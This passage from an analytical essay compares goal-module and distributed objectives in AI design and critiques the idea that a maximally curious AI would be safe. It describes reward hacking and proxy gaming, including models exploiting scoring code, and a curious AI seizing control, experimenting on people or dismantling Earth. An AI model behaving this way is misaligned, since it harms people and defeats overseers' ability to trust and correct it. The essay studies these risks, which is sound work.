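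In one experiment, agents that all minimised the same quantity learned different amounts depending on the preferences their designers gave them. The agents had to get from one corner of a 3-by-3 grid to the opposite one in four moves. Some had only the final goal, while others had an intermediate goal for each step, and ten agents of each kind were trained for 200 episodes. Agents with a strong preference for each intermediate goal all succeeded from the eighth episode onwards. Agents with only the final goal made more mistakes, and typically at least 60% of them succeeded in a given episode, but they eventually discovered all six correct routes and learned more about how the grid worked.

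Some researchers nevertheless see active inference as a route to safer AI. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes a hierarchy of agents built on language models. Each agent stores its beliefs and preferences separately, in text that people can read. Human values sit at the top, agents pass preferences down to those below them, and errors in a lower agent can't spread without approval from above. This would make the agents' goals easier to inspect than a table of numbers or the weights of a neural network, but people would still have to write those goals.

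The proposal has no experimental evidence. Wen calls the work conceptual and its predictions hypothetical, and suggests testing them on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The agents would judge their own free energy by reasoning in words about two equivalent formulas until their interpretations of the two agree. The same language model would produce both interpretations, so they might agree only because it made the same mistake twice. Wen also concedes that written beliefs may not reveal how a language model works.

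The plan for sharing out work raises a further problem, because higher agents may prefer to assign tasks to agents with a record of low free energy. A lower agent could build that record by becoming good at its job, but also by sticking to routine tasks that rarely surprise it.

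## Does building the objective in everywhere prevent drift better than a goal module?

The alternative to spreading an objective through a system is to keep it in a goal module, which scores states or plans for all the other parts. Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a well-known design of this kind. LeCun wants the core of the module to be fixed so that the agent's behaviour doesn't drift.

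### LeCun's cost module

In this design, a perception module estimates the current state of the world, s, and a world model predicts how that state would change after each possible action. A cost module turns any state, real or predicted, into a single number that LeCun compares to discomfort:

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$$

IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designers fix in advance. It measures immediate problems such as overheating or a low battery, and LeCun suggests it could also include social drives and curiosity. TC is the critic, a trainable network that forecasts future intrinsic costs. It learns by retrieving a past state from memory and adjusting its forecast for that state towards the intrinsic cost recorded some time later. For example, if a robot with a half-full battery wanders away from its charger, the intrinsic cost is still low, but a well-trained critic forecasts a high cost.

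To choose an action, the planner proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module adds up their costs. The planner revises the sequence until it can't find one with a lower total cost, carries out the first action and starts again.

LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost must be closed to both learning and outside changes, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But this protects less than it seems to. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of separate drives,

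$$IC(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s)$$

and another module, the configurator, changes the weights $u_i$ to suit the task. Suppose a robot can enter a smoky room, with a cost of 5 for damage and 1 for boredom, or stay in the corridor, with a cost of 0 for damage and 4 for boredom. With equal weights of 1, the room costs 6 and the corridor 4, so the robot stays out. If the configurator lowers the weight on damage to 0.2, the room costs 2 and the robot goes in, although neither drive has changed. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to build and train the configurator among the questions still open.

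The intrinsic cost also depends on a perception module that keeps learning. A rule that switches a heater off at 30 degrees stops working if someone replaces the Celsius thermometer with a Fahrenheit one, even though the rule hasn't changed. LeCun's design allows the cost to send training signals back into perception. Without a safeguard, perception could learn to lower the cost by representing dangerous situations as comfortable ones.

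LeCun still defends the basic idea. In August 2025 he called for hard-coded goals that would work like animals' instincts, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. These would include subservience to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) cites the 2022 design as the long-term plan, but the diagrams now show a "task cost" for achieving the goal and "guardrail costs" for safety, with no curiosity term.

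In the lecture, LeCun also describes planning at several levels. To reduce an agent's distance to Paris, the higher level gives the level below it the subgoal of reducing the distance to the airport, and guardrails apply at both levels. Even this design therefore spreads part of its objective through the system.

Researchers have built simpler systems of this kind. In *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025), a world model predicts the effects of candidate plans, a critic scores them, where lower is better, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. Developers can add penalties to the scores of plans that break safety rules.

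### What should the module contain?

Keeping the intrinsic cost fixed helps only if it was right to begin with. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that nobody yet knows how to write an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to expect a capable agent to care about people or stay under their control.

To build in empathy, designers might ask people to rate how happy the humans in thousands of video clips look, train a network to imitate the ratings, and freeze that network inside the module. The agent might then discover that videos with certain odd textures get higher ratings from the network than any real happy person does, and start making them. Freezing the network would preserve this flaw. The critic could make similar mistakes about plans unlike anything in its memory. Planning makes both problems worse, because the planner searches for whatever has an unusually low cost,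 including situations that the module or the critic misjudges.

Byrnes also objects to a built-in curiosity drive. If the agent expects that people won't give it enough new and interesting things to do, it has a reason to gain control over its situation so it can satisfy its curiosity without asking permission. Designers can't easily just remove curiosity, because the agent may need it to learn at all. The argument doesn't depend on where in the system the drive is, so it applies equally to a system in which every process is curious.

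The video example relies on a guess about how designers would implement empathy, which LeCun's paper mentions only briefly. A plain limit on arm speed near people would be harder to fool, but it would do much less. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might address the problems.

### The case for a distributed objective

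These difficulties might make a design without a goal module attractive. The claim that a distributed objective prevents drift is best treated as a hypothesis, because no published work appears to argue for it in full. The strongest case for it has three premises.

The racing boat could collect points without finishing the course. A process rewarded only for predicting its own inputs better seems to have no such shortcut, because it has no separate score that could rise without its predictions improving.

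*If the objective is built in everywhere, nobody can redirect the whole system by altering a single part.* Altering a goal module would redirect the whole system, but if a thousand processes each hold the objective, altering one leaves the other 999 unchanged.

*A system with the objective built in everywhere can't drop it without losing competence.* If every process does its job well only because it keeps trying to learn, a process that stops trying will do its job worse. A planner with a separate goal module, by contrast, will pursue a new goal just as competently if someone replaces the module's contents.

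### Does moving the objective close the gap?

The first premise confuses where a score is computed with what it measures. Let π stand for everything a system does, and suppose the proxy M and the target G use the same scale. The gap between them is

$$M(\pi) - G(\pi)$$

The gap depends on what the system does, not on which part computes M. Two systems that behave the same way have the same gap, even if one has a goal module and the other computes M in a thousand places. The weather summariser that reported 0 every day had no separate goal module, yet it got a perfect score without conveying any information.

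The location of the objective can still matter if it leads the system to learn different behaviour. One way it might do so is by changing the number of proxies. In LeCun's design, the planner relies partly on the critic's forecast. Treating costs as negative scores, let V be the forecast score of a plan, M the score it would actually get and G its true value. Then

$$V - G = (V - M) + (M - G)$$

If the critic forecasts a score of 10 for a plan that would score 7 and is worth 2, the forecast exceeds the plan's worth by 8, of which 3 comes from the bad forecast and 5 from the bad proxy.

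Searching harder widens the forecasting gap. If a planner compares 10 equally good plans and the critic's errors follow a bell curve, the critic will on average overrate the plan that looks best by about 1.5 standard deviations. With 1,000 plans, the figure rises to about 3.2. Errors in the world model cause a similar problem. *World Models* (2026), a survey that shares its title with LeCun's lecture, warns that planning further ahead makes an agent more capable but also more likely to exploit its model's mistakes.

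A distributed objective avoids this extra gap if each process reacts only to the progress it has already made. But a system that chooses what to study must forecast where it will make progress. If every process makes its own forecasts, the system can exploit many forecasts instead of one. The local scores may also not add up to the designers' overall score, as with the drivers who all lost time by taking the new road.

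### Many copies of the same mistake

Using many processes could reduce errors if their proxies were wrong in different ways. If a proxy is half luck, like the exam marks in the university example, a plan that scores 2 points above average is expected to be worth only 1 point above average. If the system instead judges plans by the average of nine such proxies with independent errors, a plan with the same score is expected to be worth about 1.8 points above average. But nine copies of the same proxy have the same errors, so the plan's expected worth would still be only 1 point above average.

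A distributed objective for learning is closer to the nine copies. If every process earns reward for prediction error, a television showing static attracts all of them. Designers could reward some processes for learning progress and others for information gain, but neither measures whether the knowledge is worth having, so averaging their scores wouldn't remove this shared flaw. Averaging also helps only if something combines the scores before the system acts, because a process that follows only its own score doesn't benefit from the accuracy of the others.

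Whether building the objective in everywhere protects against capture depends on how many copies someone must corrupt to change what the system does. If they must corrupt most of them, a thousand copies are safer than one. But if one bad part can spoil the result, more copies make the system more fragile. With 100 parts, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that at least one is corrupted is about 63%. An attacker might also not need to target each part separately. Tampering with a shared camera gives false images to every process that uses it, and editing shared code changes every process that runs it.

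A goal module is a single point of failure, but designers have only one component to guard. They can keep it on separate hardware, log every change and compare it with a trusted copy. These measures don't help if the agent feeds the module false inputs, but false inputs are a problem for both designs.

### Competence, inspection and correction

A system that stays competent in a changing world is probably still learning, but learning may no longer be its goal. An agent that wanted to win at chess or make money would also have to learn, so continued competence is little evidence of what a system is trying to achieve. A system can also keep its skills after losing the objective that produced them, at least until its surroundings change.

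The premise is weakest when applied to the designers' target, which is for the system to learn things worth knowing. A system that switches from studying biology to studying wallpaper patterns can keep improving its predictions, so competence at learning protects the proxy of better predictions without protecting that target.

If the premise were true, designers who discovered that they had chosen the wrong objective would also be unable to remove it without damaging the system. With a goal module, they may be able to change the objective and keep everything else.

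*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) shows how much changing the objective can improve a planner. The researchers tested a planner on goals 25 or 100 steps away. With its original objective, it reached 94% of the nearer goals but only 26% of the more distant ones, because the objective no longer reliably indicated which states were closer to the goal. The researchers replaced it with a learned estimate of the time needed to get from one state to another. With the same world model, the planner then reached 98% of goals at both distances.

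The learned estimate did less well with another world model, whose one-step predictions were less accurate. With that model, the planner succeeded 14% of the time using the original objective, 34% using the learned estimate and 70% using a simpler measure based on position. So although a goal module makes it easy to try a new objective, the best choice may depend on the rest of the system. These experiments also had clear goals, so the researchers could see at once when an objective was failing, but nobody has such a clear test for whether knowledge is worth having.

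People may know where an objective is without understanding it. They can read a goal module that is a short formula, but if the module contains a large neural network trained to recognise empathy, they may not know what it rewards. A distributed objective can be just as simple as a short formula, since one short learning rule may apply everywhere. However, people may not be able to tell from the rule alone what the processes do together, and correcting the rule could mean retraining all of them.

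The goal module is better on these practical points as long as people keep control of it, but the distributed design is better when one part is likely to be damaged and the other parts can outvote it.

### Why a system may not pursue its reward

The comparison so far assumes that each system pursues the objective its designers gave it. Under either design, though, a system can learn a different goal (learned-goal mismatch).

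An agent rewarded for learning might train in a library where the new books are always on the left-hand shelf. It could learn to look for new information, or it could learn to go to the left-hand shelf. Both habits earn the same reward there, so training doesn't favor either one. If the agent moves to a library where the left-hand shelf holds duplicates, only the first habit still leads to learning. Further training might correct the other habit, but the agent could waste a lot of time first, and an agent that is no longer being trained would never correct it.

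*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. It gives three reasons why this assumption fails. The model may be too small to represent the best solution, which causes approximation error. It trains on limited data that differs from the situations it will later face, which causes estimation error. Training may also stop before finding the best solution for that data, which causes optimisation error.

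For example, suppose the best possible predictor has an average loss of 1 bit on new data, and the best network of a given size has a loss of 1.1. The network that fits the training data best has a loss of 1.25 on new data, and training actually produces one with a loss of 1.3. The three errors are then 0.1, 0.15 and 0.05 bits. Optimisation error can also be negative, although the paper says that none of the three can be, because stopping training early sometimes gives better predictions on new data than fitting the training data as closely as possible.

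Estimation error matters most for learned goals because limited data can make a wrong rule look right. The paper gives the example of a vision model that learns to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them, and fails when an insect appears against an unusual background. A curious agent's actions also determine what data it trains on, so if it always goes to the left-hand shelf, it may never see the evidence that would correct the habit.

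The paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI, because they can't know in advance when more optimisation will become harmful. It describes severe failure as a plausible default, but the mathematical results it relies on cover only particular families of probability distributions. The Objective Satisfaction Assumption is also so strict that a chess program fails it by making one bad move in a million games, yet nobody would conclude that the program has a goal other than winning. Imperfect training shows that a mismatch is possible, but not that the system has a different goal or that the difference is dangerous.

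### Is reward what a trained agent wants?

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target of a trained agent. In common forms of reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for reaching new rooms may learn to seek new rooms, doors or simply forward movement, without ever representing the reward itself. On this view, it is a mistake to assume that training will produce an agent that seeks whatever behaviour would earn the most reward.

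This weakens the encryption objection as a prediction, because an agent trained on compression progress might learn to pursue experiments for their own sake. In that case, the mismatch between the learned goal and the proxy would protect the designers from the proxy's flaw. But they couldn't count on this, because the agent might equally learn to pursue something useless.

The argument may apply less well to agents that plan. LeCun's planner explicitly searches for actions with a low predicted cost, so it pursues its objective, or at least the critic's forecast of it. Long training in varied situations may also favour agents that pursue reward directly, since simpler habits keep failing. The models that exploited METR's scoring code may have been pursuing reward directly, or they may have learned a general habit of passing tests by any available means. Their behaviour alone doesn't show which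 explanation is right.

### Learned goals in the two designs

A goal module reduces one source of mismatch by making the system check its plans against a stated objective. But LeCun's agent doesn't always plan. Planning takes a lot of computation, so the agent also trains a faster policy to imitate the planner's choices. This policy turns states into actions without using the world model or the cost module. If the planner went to the left-hand shelf because the new books were there, the policy may learn only to go left. If designers then corrected the intrinsic cost, the agent's plans would change, but the policy would stay the same until the agent planned again and retrained it.

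A distributed objective has a similar problem in more places. Each process learns habits that improved its own score during training, and different processes may learn different habits. One might learn to seek new information, and another to send signals that its neighbours can easily predict. Unless these processes keep learning, nothing guarantees that they will return to the objective that trained them. Even if they keep learning, they may settle into behaviour that never exposes the mistake.

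Building the objective into every process could help prevent drift if the processes made independent mistakes and their outputs corrected one another. But processes that train on the same narrow experience will tend to learn the same wrong rule. With either design, developers can't rely on reading the objective alone. They also have to test what the system does in situations where the intended goal and the goals it may have learned instead lead to different actions.

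### The need for an outside measure

A fully distributed objective, in which each process scores itself on its own data, also lacks a measure that the learner can't touch. The only guarantee so far against a learner collecting reward for progress it hasn't made, Mittal and Gupta's audit theorem, relies on such a measure. Their audit set resembles LeCun's intrinsic cost, since designers fix both in advance and protect both from the system being scored.

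If designers instead gave each process its own sealed audit set, a hundred processes would need a hundred protected sets, and the worst-case total false reward would be about a hundred times as large. The guarantee would also cover only each process's improvement on its own set, and those improvements might not add up to anything the designers want.

An ordinary goal module doesn't automatically qualify for the guarantee either. The audit theorem concerns actual changes in performance, while a planner scores imagined states. LeCun's planner can also query the cost module without limit and calculate which small change to a plan would lower the cost fastest. A learner with that kind of access to an audit set could find the set's weaknesses. The best-protected measure is therefore outside the whole system and unavailable for planning.

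The two designs can be combined. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes an agent in which one part learns by observing and another by acting. A controller that stays fixed during the agent's life monitors signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, determines when each part learns, and can supply internal rewards. An outer process, similar to evolution, scores the agent's whole life with a hand-written measure of success and uses the scores to improve the design of later agents.

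This arrangement has both local learning and an outside measure, but Dupoux and colleagues don't claim that it prevents drift. They note that evolution shaped animals to reproduce, yet animals follow proxies such as play and exploration. These proxies can lead to addiction or self-harm when they no longer suit the environment, and artificial agents that rely on similar signals may have similar problems. They suggest that people may need to audit such agents and be able to constrain the controller. The controller would then be a goal module in one important respect, since people could intervene there.

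### How to test the two designs

No published experiment appears to compare a goal module directly with a distributed objective. Researchers could test this by building two versions of a system that explores a simulated laboratory. Both would have the same parts, data, computing budget and proxy M, the sum of all the parts' learning progress. In one version, a goal module would calculate M and send it to every part. In the other, each part would earn reward only for its own progress. A third version could add a sealed audit set to the local rewards.

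To measure G, the researchers would write questions they consider worth answering about the laboratory, and keep the answers out of training. They would then train each version for progressively longer and see whether G kept rising with M. Since parts that receive only the total may learn more slowly, the fairest comparison would be between systems with the same M, even if one took more steps to reach it.

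The laboratory should also contain opportunities to cheat, such as a noisy screen, an encryption device and a score that one part of the system can overwrite. To test for learned-goal mismatch, the researchers could move the useful experiments to a different room after training and see whether the system follows them. They could also decide that one subject no longer counts, then measure how much retraining each version needs and how much other knowledge it loses.

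If the distributed version's G kept rising at levels of M where the other version's G fell, that would be evidence for the hypothesis. The arguments above predict a less favourable result, in which both versions would pursue the noisy screen or the encryption device whenever M rewarded it, and would differ mainly in how they responded to tampering and correction.

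## Would an AI that sought knowledge faithfully be safe for people?

If designers solved the measurement problem, so that a system earned reward only for real additions to its knowledge, they would still have to ask whether knowledge was the right target. An AI could harm people while learning a great deal that is true and worth knowing.

Elon Musk is the best-known defender of the view that a faithful knowledge-seeking AI would be safe for people. He founded the AI company xAI in 2023 and runs SpaceX, which has since absorbed it.

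### Musk's case for curiosity

When Musk presented xAI in July 2023, he said it aimed to build a general AI that tries to understand the universe (Fortune, 2023). He also offered this aim as a safety plan. Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes Musk's argument that a maximally curious AI would be "pro-humanity" because a world with people in it is more interesting than one without, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. Musk preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

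He also worried about the "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's evil counterpart in Nintendo's games. The idea is that an AI that learns good behaviour in detail also learns its opposite, and might flip to it. Alexander sees little evidence for this, since OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against praising Hitler and it does not suddenly start doing so. Alexander adds that if the effect were real, a curious AI could also flip, and come to prefer something dull, such as moon dust, to people.

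Musk has kept making the argument. The News' *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*, from early 2026, quotes him calling a maximally curious AI "the safest AI", although the quoted video may be older. He gave a fuller version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He reasoned that an AI can't understand the universe unless it exists, so it will want intelligence to last and spread. It must also be rigorous about the truth, because a deluded AI would only think it understood. And it would want to see how humanity develops. He argued that killing everyone would free up enough resources for only a few more similar robots, and would destroy the information that humanity could still provide.

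Musk does not call this a guarantee. He told Patel that these were "only probabilities" and that he did not expect people to control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. Landymore (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* that in August 2026 Musk told staff at Cursor, a software company SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore finds this senseless, since it shouldn't matter who builds something nobody can control. It could matter if the first builder were able to give the AI good values that lasted after people lost control, but then the case for hurrying depends on whether curiosity is a good value.

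The company makes more modest claims in its own statements. xAI's *Our Mission* is headed "Understand the Universe" but does not present curiosity as a safety measure. SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* describes the company's chatbot, Grok, as designed to "maximize truth and objectivity". That aim is different from curiosity, because a chatbot can answer accurately without wanting to learn anything.

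Patel asked Musk how xAI would stop its models from cheating on their rewards. Musk described tools for tracing a model's mistakes back to the training stage that caused them. Such tools would be useful whatever the objective. He also said that reality is the best test, because nobody can fool physics. Patel replied that an AI could still fool people about what it had done. If an AI designs an engine and the engine runs, people learn that the AI understood the physics, but not whether it told them everything about the engine. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the safety situation at xAI as quite bad. He reports that the former safety team had left, and that Musk responded that safety is everyone's job there.

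### More interesting than what?

An AI that wanted as much knowledge as possible would compare people with the best other use of the same resources, not just with rocks, as Musk does. Suppose the AI would learn 100 units of knowledge a year from Earth with people on it, 1 unit from Earth as bare rock, and 1,000 from a giant laboratory built out of the Earth. The AI would build the laboratory, even though people would be a hundred times as interesting as rocks.

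Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make this objection in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and restate it in its online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. They argue that happy, healthy and free people are not an especially efficient means of producing truths. Patel raised a similar point with Musk, who answered that many copies of the same robot would be less interesting than people. Patel then suggested that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot.

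Musk's best reply is that, in a universe with so much other material, the AI would give up very little by sparing one planet, and it couldn't learn how humanity turns out any other way. This is a fair point, but nobody can say how much an AI would value that knowledge compared with what it might learn from a laboratory. The efficiency argument therefore doesn't prove that a curious AI would kill everyone, but it does show that people's survival would depend on how the AI compared the two by its own standards.

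Even if people survived, they could be treated badly. Alexander points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It would have a sound scientific reason, because experiments can settle questions that observation can't. For example, observing that depressed people often sleep badly doesn't show which problem causes the other. Keeping a random half of a large group awake for a month would help answer that question. Human researchers refrain from such experiments because they care about their subjects or have to obey ethics rules, and an AI that valued only knowledge would have neither reason. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, concludes that the outcome would probably be horrible even if an AI found something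 like humans the most fascinating thing possible.

The AI might also lose interest in people. Alexander gives the example of scientists who built colonies of contented rats, saw what happened, and went back to less pleasant experiments. Information gain from any fixed subject tends to shrink, as it did for the coin of unknown bias. If the AI learned 100 units of information from people in the first year and 10% less each year after that, and could learn a steady 10 units a year by using the same resources elsewhere, it would switch after 22 years. Humanity keeps changing, unlike a coin, so the AI might never learn so little from people that it switched. But it would then have a reason to keep people's lives changing, including through wars and disasters if it learned more from these than from peace.

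Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals, and run simulations of them, most in little detail. Once it had learned the general principles of intelligent life, it would take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. He says this partly as a joke, but each step follows if simulations take few resources and the AI values only knowledge. Even an AI that wanted to keep people around could endanger them if answering its remaining questions required the kind of potentially fatal experiment discussed earlier.

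### Could training produce the intended curiosity?

So far we have assumed that the AI wants exactly what its designers meant by knowledge. Alexander doubts that designers could ensure this, because even an AI trained with a perfect reward could learn a different goal from the one rewarded.

In one thought experiment, an AI is rewarded for acting curious. It uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity. But it may have learned to maximise its knowledge of every atom in the solar system, and could eventually destroy the solar system so that nothing was left for it to learn. It may be curious about existing things but not possible ones, and forbid people to have children because they would make the world more complicated. Or it may value complexity in a technical sense and, in a planet-scale version of the noisy TV problem, replace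 people with random noise.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite Grok's behaviour in 2025 as evidence that developers can't give an AI precise desires. xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk tried changing the instructions and complained that the problem lay in the underlying model. The episode shows that xAI could not reliably get the behaviour it wanted from a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about curiosity, since the instruction concerned political claims and Grok was not an agent rewarded for learning.

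Alexander acknowledges that mismatch is a problem for every goal, but he thinks curiosity is a worse choice than obedience. Musk could order an obedient AI to be curious, and order it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI that was curious above all else would have no reason to stop. Developers can also practise making AI obedient on ordinary office work, long before the stakes are high. They could later ask an obedient AI to help with safety research, whereas a curious one might prefer to study insects. This advice assumes that developers can train an AI to be obedient, which Alexander says they had not yet managed either.

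### Curiosity as an end and as a means

Musk's argument also assumes that an AI must value knowledge for its own sake to be good at finding it. Soares disputes this in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. "Curiosity" can mean a pleasure people value in itself, the drive evolution gave them, or useful behaviour such as noticing a surprise and investigating it until it makes sense. An AI that achieves difficult things will probably need the behaviour, but that doesn't mean it will have the drive or the pleasure. Similarly, an AI sent to fetch coffee can avoid walking in front of trucks without fearing death, because being hit would stop it from fetching the coffee.

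A small calculation shows how this works. A robot has to deliver medicine. The main road takes 60 minutes, and a shortcut takes 30 minutes if a bridge is open and 90 if it is closed. The robot thinks both are equally likely, so either route takes 60 minutes on average. It can also spend 5 minutes checking a camera at the bridge. It would then take the shortcut if the bridge is open and the main road if not, for an average of

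$$5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(60) = 50 \text{ minutes}$$

The robot checks the camera because this saves 10 minutes. It gets no reward for learning about the bridge itself, so it wouldn't look if it had nothing to deliver. A robot rewarded for information gain would receive 1 bit of reward for looking, whether or not it had a delivery to make.

An AI that explores very well may not value knowledge, or people as a source of it. This undermines the hope that any sufficiently intelligent machine will share at least one human value. It also means designers might get the benefits of exploration without giving an AI a goal that competes with people's interests.

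Steven Byrnes, whose criticisms of LeCun's cost module appeared earlier, thinks designers will still need a curiosity drive, at least early in training. The robot could calculate the value of checking the camera because it already understood roads and bridges. A system that knows almost nothing can't work out which observations will be useful, and rare outside rewards give it little guidance. Byrnes points to the success of curiosity bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge and to the curiosity of animals much simpler than humans. He expects developers to add a curiosity term to the reward because their systems won't become capable without it.

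Byrnes considers curiosity useful for capability but bad for alignment, because an AI may satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people value. For example, a curious AI might want to rescue someone from a burning house and also want to see how people behave when they are on fire.

A reader commenting on Soares's essay argues that machines may not need curiosity even in training. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain, but developers can copy a trained network into every new robot. A fleet of robots can pool its experience, learn from the enormous record of human behaviour, and explore by having each robot act on a different theory of the world and report what happened, so no single robot would have to be curious. This is plausible where data is plentiful or failure does little harm, but less convincing for a new science, where no one has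 recorded the relevant experience and each experiment may be expensive.

Byrnes, who agrees with Soares about mature systems, thinks developers might be able to switch off the curiosity drive once an AI is intelligent enough to see when information would be useful. He compares this to a chess program, which can learn to protect its queen without a built-in drive to do so. But switching off the reward might not remove the habits it produced. An AI trained for years with a curiosity reward might still tend to experiment without it, so developers would have to test for that directly.

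### Would more knowledge make an AI kinder?

A different defence of knowledge-seeking comes from critical rationalism, Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows as people guess at explanations and criticise the guesses. The physicist David Deutsch applies this to ethics as well as science. He told John Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge. If he is right, an AI that kept learning would also keep correcting its moral mistakes.

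He sets out the argument in an interview with Sam Harris, *Surviving the Cosmos*. A creative being has to decide what to do, so it must have some morality. Moral ideas are a kind of knowledge, and people improve them by finding their errors. These ideas don't rest on fixed basic desires. People are born with a fear of heights, yet parachutists turn that fear into fun, and some people decide never to have sex. A creative AI would begin with human moral ideas because it would grow up in human culture, and it would change them only where it saw an improvement.

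In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch and the psychologist Steven Pinker debated with the podcaster Joseph Walker whether such an AI could keep one fixed goal and learn everything else. Deutsch imagined a machine built in 1900 to find ways of generating more electricity. It would have to choose between steam, chemical and solar power, and nobody could have told it that the answer might lie in uranium. He argued that it would need values it could revise to choose well, or it would eventually reach a dead end. Pinker replied that a machine might need no limits on its knowledge and still have limits on its goals, as a thermostat does. Pinker's argument seems stronger for this example, because the machine could abandon steam for uranium and revise every intermediate aim while keeping electricity as its only final goal.

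Deutsch's conclusion assumes that better knowledge changes what an agent ultimately wants in a way that is good for people. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in "Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser", part of *If Anyone Builds It*. They argue that if an AI's one overriding goal were to make tiny titanium cubes, learning more would make it better at producing them but give it no reason to adopt friendship or justice as a goal instead, because that would not yield more cubes. Even an AI that wanted to improve its own values would judge the improvements by its existing preferences, which might be just as strange.

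Someone can also know what is good without pursuing it. A swindler may understand honesty well and use that understanding to look honest. Deutsch could answer that the swindler doesn't fully understand honesty, and that anyone who did would stop swindling. On that view, moral knowledge includes the motivation to act on it, which a reward for accurate predictions doesn't test. An AI could earn its full reward by predicting every moral judgement a wise person would make, while treating those judgements as facts about people rather than as reasons to act.

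When Harris pressed him, Deutsch conceded that there is no "magical force for good" and that people could build a dangerous AI, just as they have done dangerous things before. He compares AIs to teenagers. He told Walker that societies with traditions of criticism raise children so well that at most about one in 100 million becomes a serious danger. Unlike children, though, an AI would not share the biology of the people raising it. Harris also pointed out that an AI thinking a million times faster than people would do about 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Deutsch answered that after its first year's worth of thinking, the AI would want to take people along with it, and that brain implants could help them keep up. Harris doubted that the implants would be ready in time.

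The argument also supports Musk less than it first appears to. Deutsch is defending creative AI, whose goals can change, and he distinguishes it sharply from existing AI. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), he argues that existing systems make no moral judgements and only carry out those of their programmers. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and it is now harder to say which systems count as creative. But an AI with a permanent goal of maximising its knowledge would seem not to count, because it could never conclude that something else mattered more. Deutsch would leave an AI free to reach that conclusion, and he warns that imposing fixed ideas on a creative mind invites a revolt.

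### Would a knowledge-seeker need other minds?

If knowledge grows through criticism, an AI might need critics. In *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?*, the pseudonymous blogger damianreloaded101 (2026) argues that people could be valuable to a superintelligence because their unpredictability could expose its blind spots. Musk makes the related point to Patel that understanding the universe calls for different types of intelligence as well as more of it.

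This argument works only if an AI couldn't simulate people without a lot of computing power, as damianreloaded101 accepts. That may well be true, because human behaviour depends on bodies and surroundings that are hard to model, and small errors in a simulation can grow until it misses ideas a real person would have had.

The AI would still need only some other minds, which might not be human. It could build AIs with different training and have them criticise one another. It might also need very few people, since a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people estimates opinion in a country of any size to within about 3 percentage points. A small sample would supply far fewer rare and original ideas, so an AI that wanted those would have a reason to keep a larger population. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, warns against this style of reasoning, in which people start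 from an outcome they like and then look for a motive that would lead an AI to it.

An AI that needs critics has some reason to treat people well, because frightened captives would tell it what it wanted to hear. But it has reason to protect only the freedom that makes people useful as critics. Its need for critics gives it no reason to protect infants, people too ill to argue, or anyone at all once it has found better critics elsewhere.
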